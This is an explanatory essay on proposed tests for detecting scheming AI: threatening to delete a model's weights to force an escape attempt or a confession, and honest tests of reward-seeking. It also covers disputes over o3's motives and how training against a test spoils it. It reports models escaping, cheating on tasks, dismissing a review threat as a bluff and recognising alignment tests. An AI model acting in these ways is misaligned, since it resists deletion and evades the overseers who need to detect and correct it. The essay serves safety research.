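Guive proposes a test meant to remove a schemer's reason to wait. He first saw the idea in a short post by Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize. Experimenters train a model in a secure data centre and tell it that they will soon delete its weights, or parameters. They really will delete them unless the model escapes, or admits to scheming and lets them study it in return for a later reward. Behaving well no longer leads to release, so a schemer that needs to survive has to try to escape or accept the deal.

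He published his own forecasts, which the table combines with his 10% starting probability. The last row follows from the other two.

| What the AI does | Probability if it is a schemer | Probability if it is not | Probability afterwards that it is a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to escape | 55% | 5% | 55% |
| Accepts deletion | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| Anything else, such as bargaining | 15% | 5% | 25% |

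The figures are guesses, but publishing them before a trial makes the result harder to reinterpret. They also show which objections matter most. If the test made every schemer try to escape, an attempt would raise the probability of scheming to 69% rather than 55%. If experimenters instead reduced false alarms from 5% to 1%, an attempt would raise it to 86%.

Guive considers three reasons why a schemer might accept deletion. One is that it might not believe the threat. To make the threat credible, he suggests that the experimenters sign a contract to pay a third party a ruinous sum, perhaps $10 billion, if they spare a model that accepts deletion. They would then show the model the contract and press coverage of it.

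A schemer might also accept deletion so that people go on building similar AIs. That makes sense only if it expects those AIs to share its goals and doesn't mind which AI achieves them. Whether it should expect this depends on how one reads the argument that predicts schemers by counting possible goals. On one reading, each training run picks a goal more or less at random from those that fit. A schemer's successors would then probably have different goals, so it would have little reason to accept deletion for their sake. On another reading, the argument expresses only our ignorance of which goal training will produce, and a schemer might be able to predict its successors' goals even if we can't. So anyone who relies on the random reading to predict schemers can't easily use loyalty to successors to explain why a model accepted deletion.

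The remaining reason is that the AI might expect future agents to reward it for its sacrifice, even though the reward would come too late to influence what it did. But people who survive into the far future might equally want to reward an AI that had revealed the danger. Unless one of these rewards seems much more likely than the other, the prospect of reward gives a schemer no clear reason to accept.

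A harmless model might try to escape because it is imitating stories about AIs. Roger Grosse and colleagues developed a way to estimate which training texts most influenced a given output. When they applied it to a model's answer to a question about being shut down, one of the most influential texts was a dialogue with the murderous computer HAL from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Guive would discount an escape attempt that such texts had strongly influenced. This could discard real cases, because an AI that learned from fiction to value its survival would still value it.

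An escape attempt also wouldn't show that the AI was a schemer, which by definition behaves well in training in order to gain power. The AI could have tried to escape only because it wanted to go on existing.

Some readers of the proposal thought most of its value came from the reward for confessing, which developers could offer without threatening to delete anything. But without the threat, a schemer could turn down the reward and wait for a better opportunity, so a model's refusal would be weaker evidence that it wasn't scheming. Deletion is expensive, because a company would have to train a model only to destroy it, and it may be wrong if the model has interests that matter morally. Experimenters could instead copy a model partway through training, randomly alter one copy and threaten only that one. This would cost less, but the threatened copy would have more reason to think its goals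 would survive in the other.

### Honest tests

A model that cares only about reward in the current episode loses nothing if developers delete it afterwards, so the threat of deletion might not expose it. Alex Mallen's essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research describes "honest tests" that might expose it. Developers give the AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, tell it truthfully what is happening, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The AI will probably understand that doing so may prevent its release, but if it cares only about current reward, it should do it anyway.

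An influence-seeker and a schemer should both decline. The table compares what the two tests would show for idealised motives, assuming the AI believes what the experimenters tell it.

| What the AI wants | Threat of deletion | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended | Accepts deletion | Declines |
| Reward in the current episode | Accepts, if deletion comes after the episode | Takes the reward |
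| Influence in deployment | Resists or bargains | Declines |
| A long-term goal that requires its own survival | Resists or bargains | Declines |
| A long-term goal that similar AIs could achieve | May accept deletion | Declines |

Using both tests would distinguish more motives than either alone, but an AI with a long-term goal that its successors could achieve might still look just like an aligned one.

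This test relies heavily on the AI believing the offer. Mallen warns that the AI may suspect that developers will interrupt the test and train against whatever it does. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to be more trusting, though he thinks neither is certain to work. He also notes that an AI that has always sought reward may never have had to choose between reward and being kept, and might avoid notice the first time it does, as an influence-seeker would. Declining the offer is therefore weak evidence against reward-seeking, unless researchers can show that the AI believed the offer and that similar AIs known to seek reward accept it.

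### Why o3's motives remain unclassified

Researchers saw plenty of suspicious behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and still disagreed about the motive. Bronson Schoen, who helped examine the model's reasoning at the end of its capability training, says a common reaction was that o3 was just seeking reward in the current episode, and so was less worrying than a schemer. He thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

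Schoen reports that almost any task set off long reasoning in o3 about the task's real purpose, including what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. The reasoning was so convoluted that it would fit nearly any account of the model's aims. In one case the instructions said that people would review its reasoning if it exploited a hint, and o3 decided this was a bluff. Such suspicion makes it harder to learn a model's aims from honest tests, which would normally be the way to find out.

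One critic answered that o3's crude cheating was evidence about its aims, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid cheating that developers can easily notice and train away. Schoen replied that a schemer might correctly expect to get away with it, since developers seldom respond to crude cheating in a toy task with retraining that would change a model's deeper aims. OpenAI did release o3, which still cheats in ordinary use. A model that first sought reward as a means to power might also come to seek reward out of habit, without thinking about power in most tasks. Schoen doubts that o3 was pursuing a hidden long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough.

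The disagreement is about how likely a schemer is to cheat so openly. If reward-seekers cheat this way 60% of the time and schemers 6%, observing such cheating favours reward-seeking by 10 to 1, but if schemers do it 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of planting opposite beliefs in two copies of a model. One copy would be taught that developers extensively retrain models they catch cheating, and the other that developers release such models anyway. A model that cared only about current reward should cheat equally often in both cases. If the copy that expected retraining cheated less, that would be evidence that the model also cared about what happened to it later, but it would not show why the model cared.

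### Training against a test

Developers who find signs of bad motives want to train them away, but doing so can ruin the test that found them. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, of which 100 are schemers, and gives each a test that flags 80% of schemers and 10% of the rest. Twenty schemers and 810 others pass, so 2.4% of the models that pass are schemers.

Now suppose the company trains every flagged model until it passes. Training removes the hidden aim from 40 of the 80 flagged schemers, but the other 40 only learn to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, and 60 of them are schemers, down from 100. But a model that passes now has a 6% chance of being a schemer, up from 2.4% before this training. Repeating the test would reveal nothing, because every model would pass.

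Redwood Research expects this problem with honest tests, because a reward-seeker trained against them may learn not to believe the offer. Keeping a test out of training is not enough if developers keep changing the training until the results improve. Suppose none of their methods removes a hidden aim, but each resulting model has a 20% chance of passing anyway. If they try up to ten methods and stop at the first pass, they will get a pass about 89% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

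Mallen thinks competition will make it hard for companies to resist training models until they pass safety tests, because a company whose models keep failing must release a model it knows to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind its rivals. Schoen says that o3 cheated less after safety training partly because the model had learned to recognise alignment tests. Developers can preserve some of the evidence that tests provide by holding one back, using it only once after they have finished changing the training, and reporting how many versions of the model they tried before one passed.
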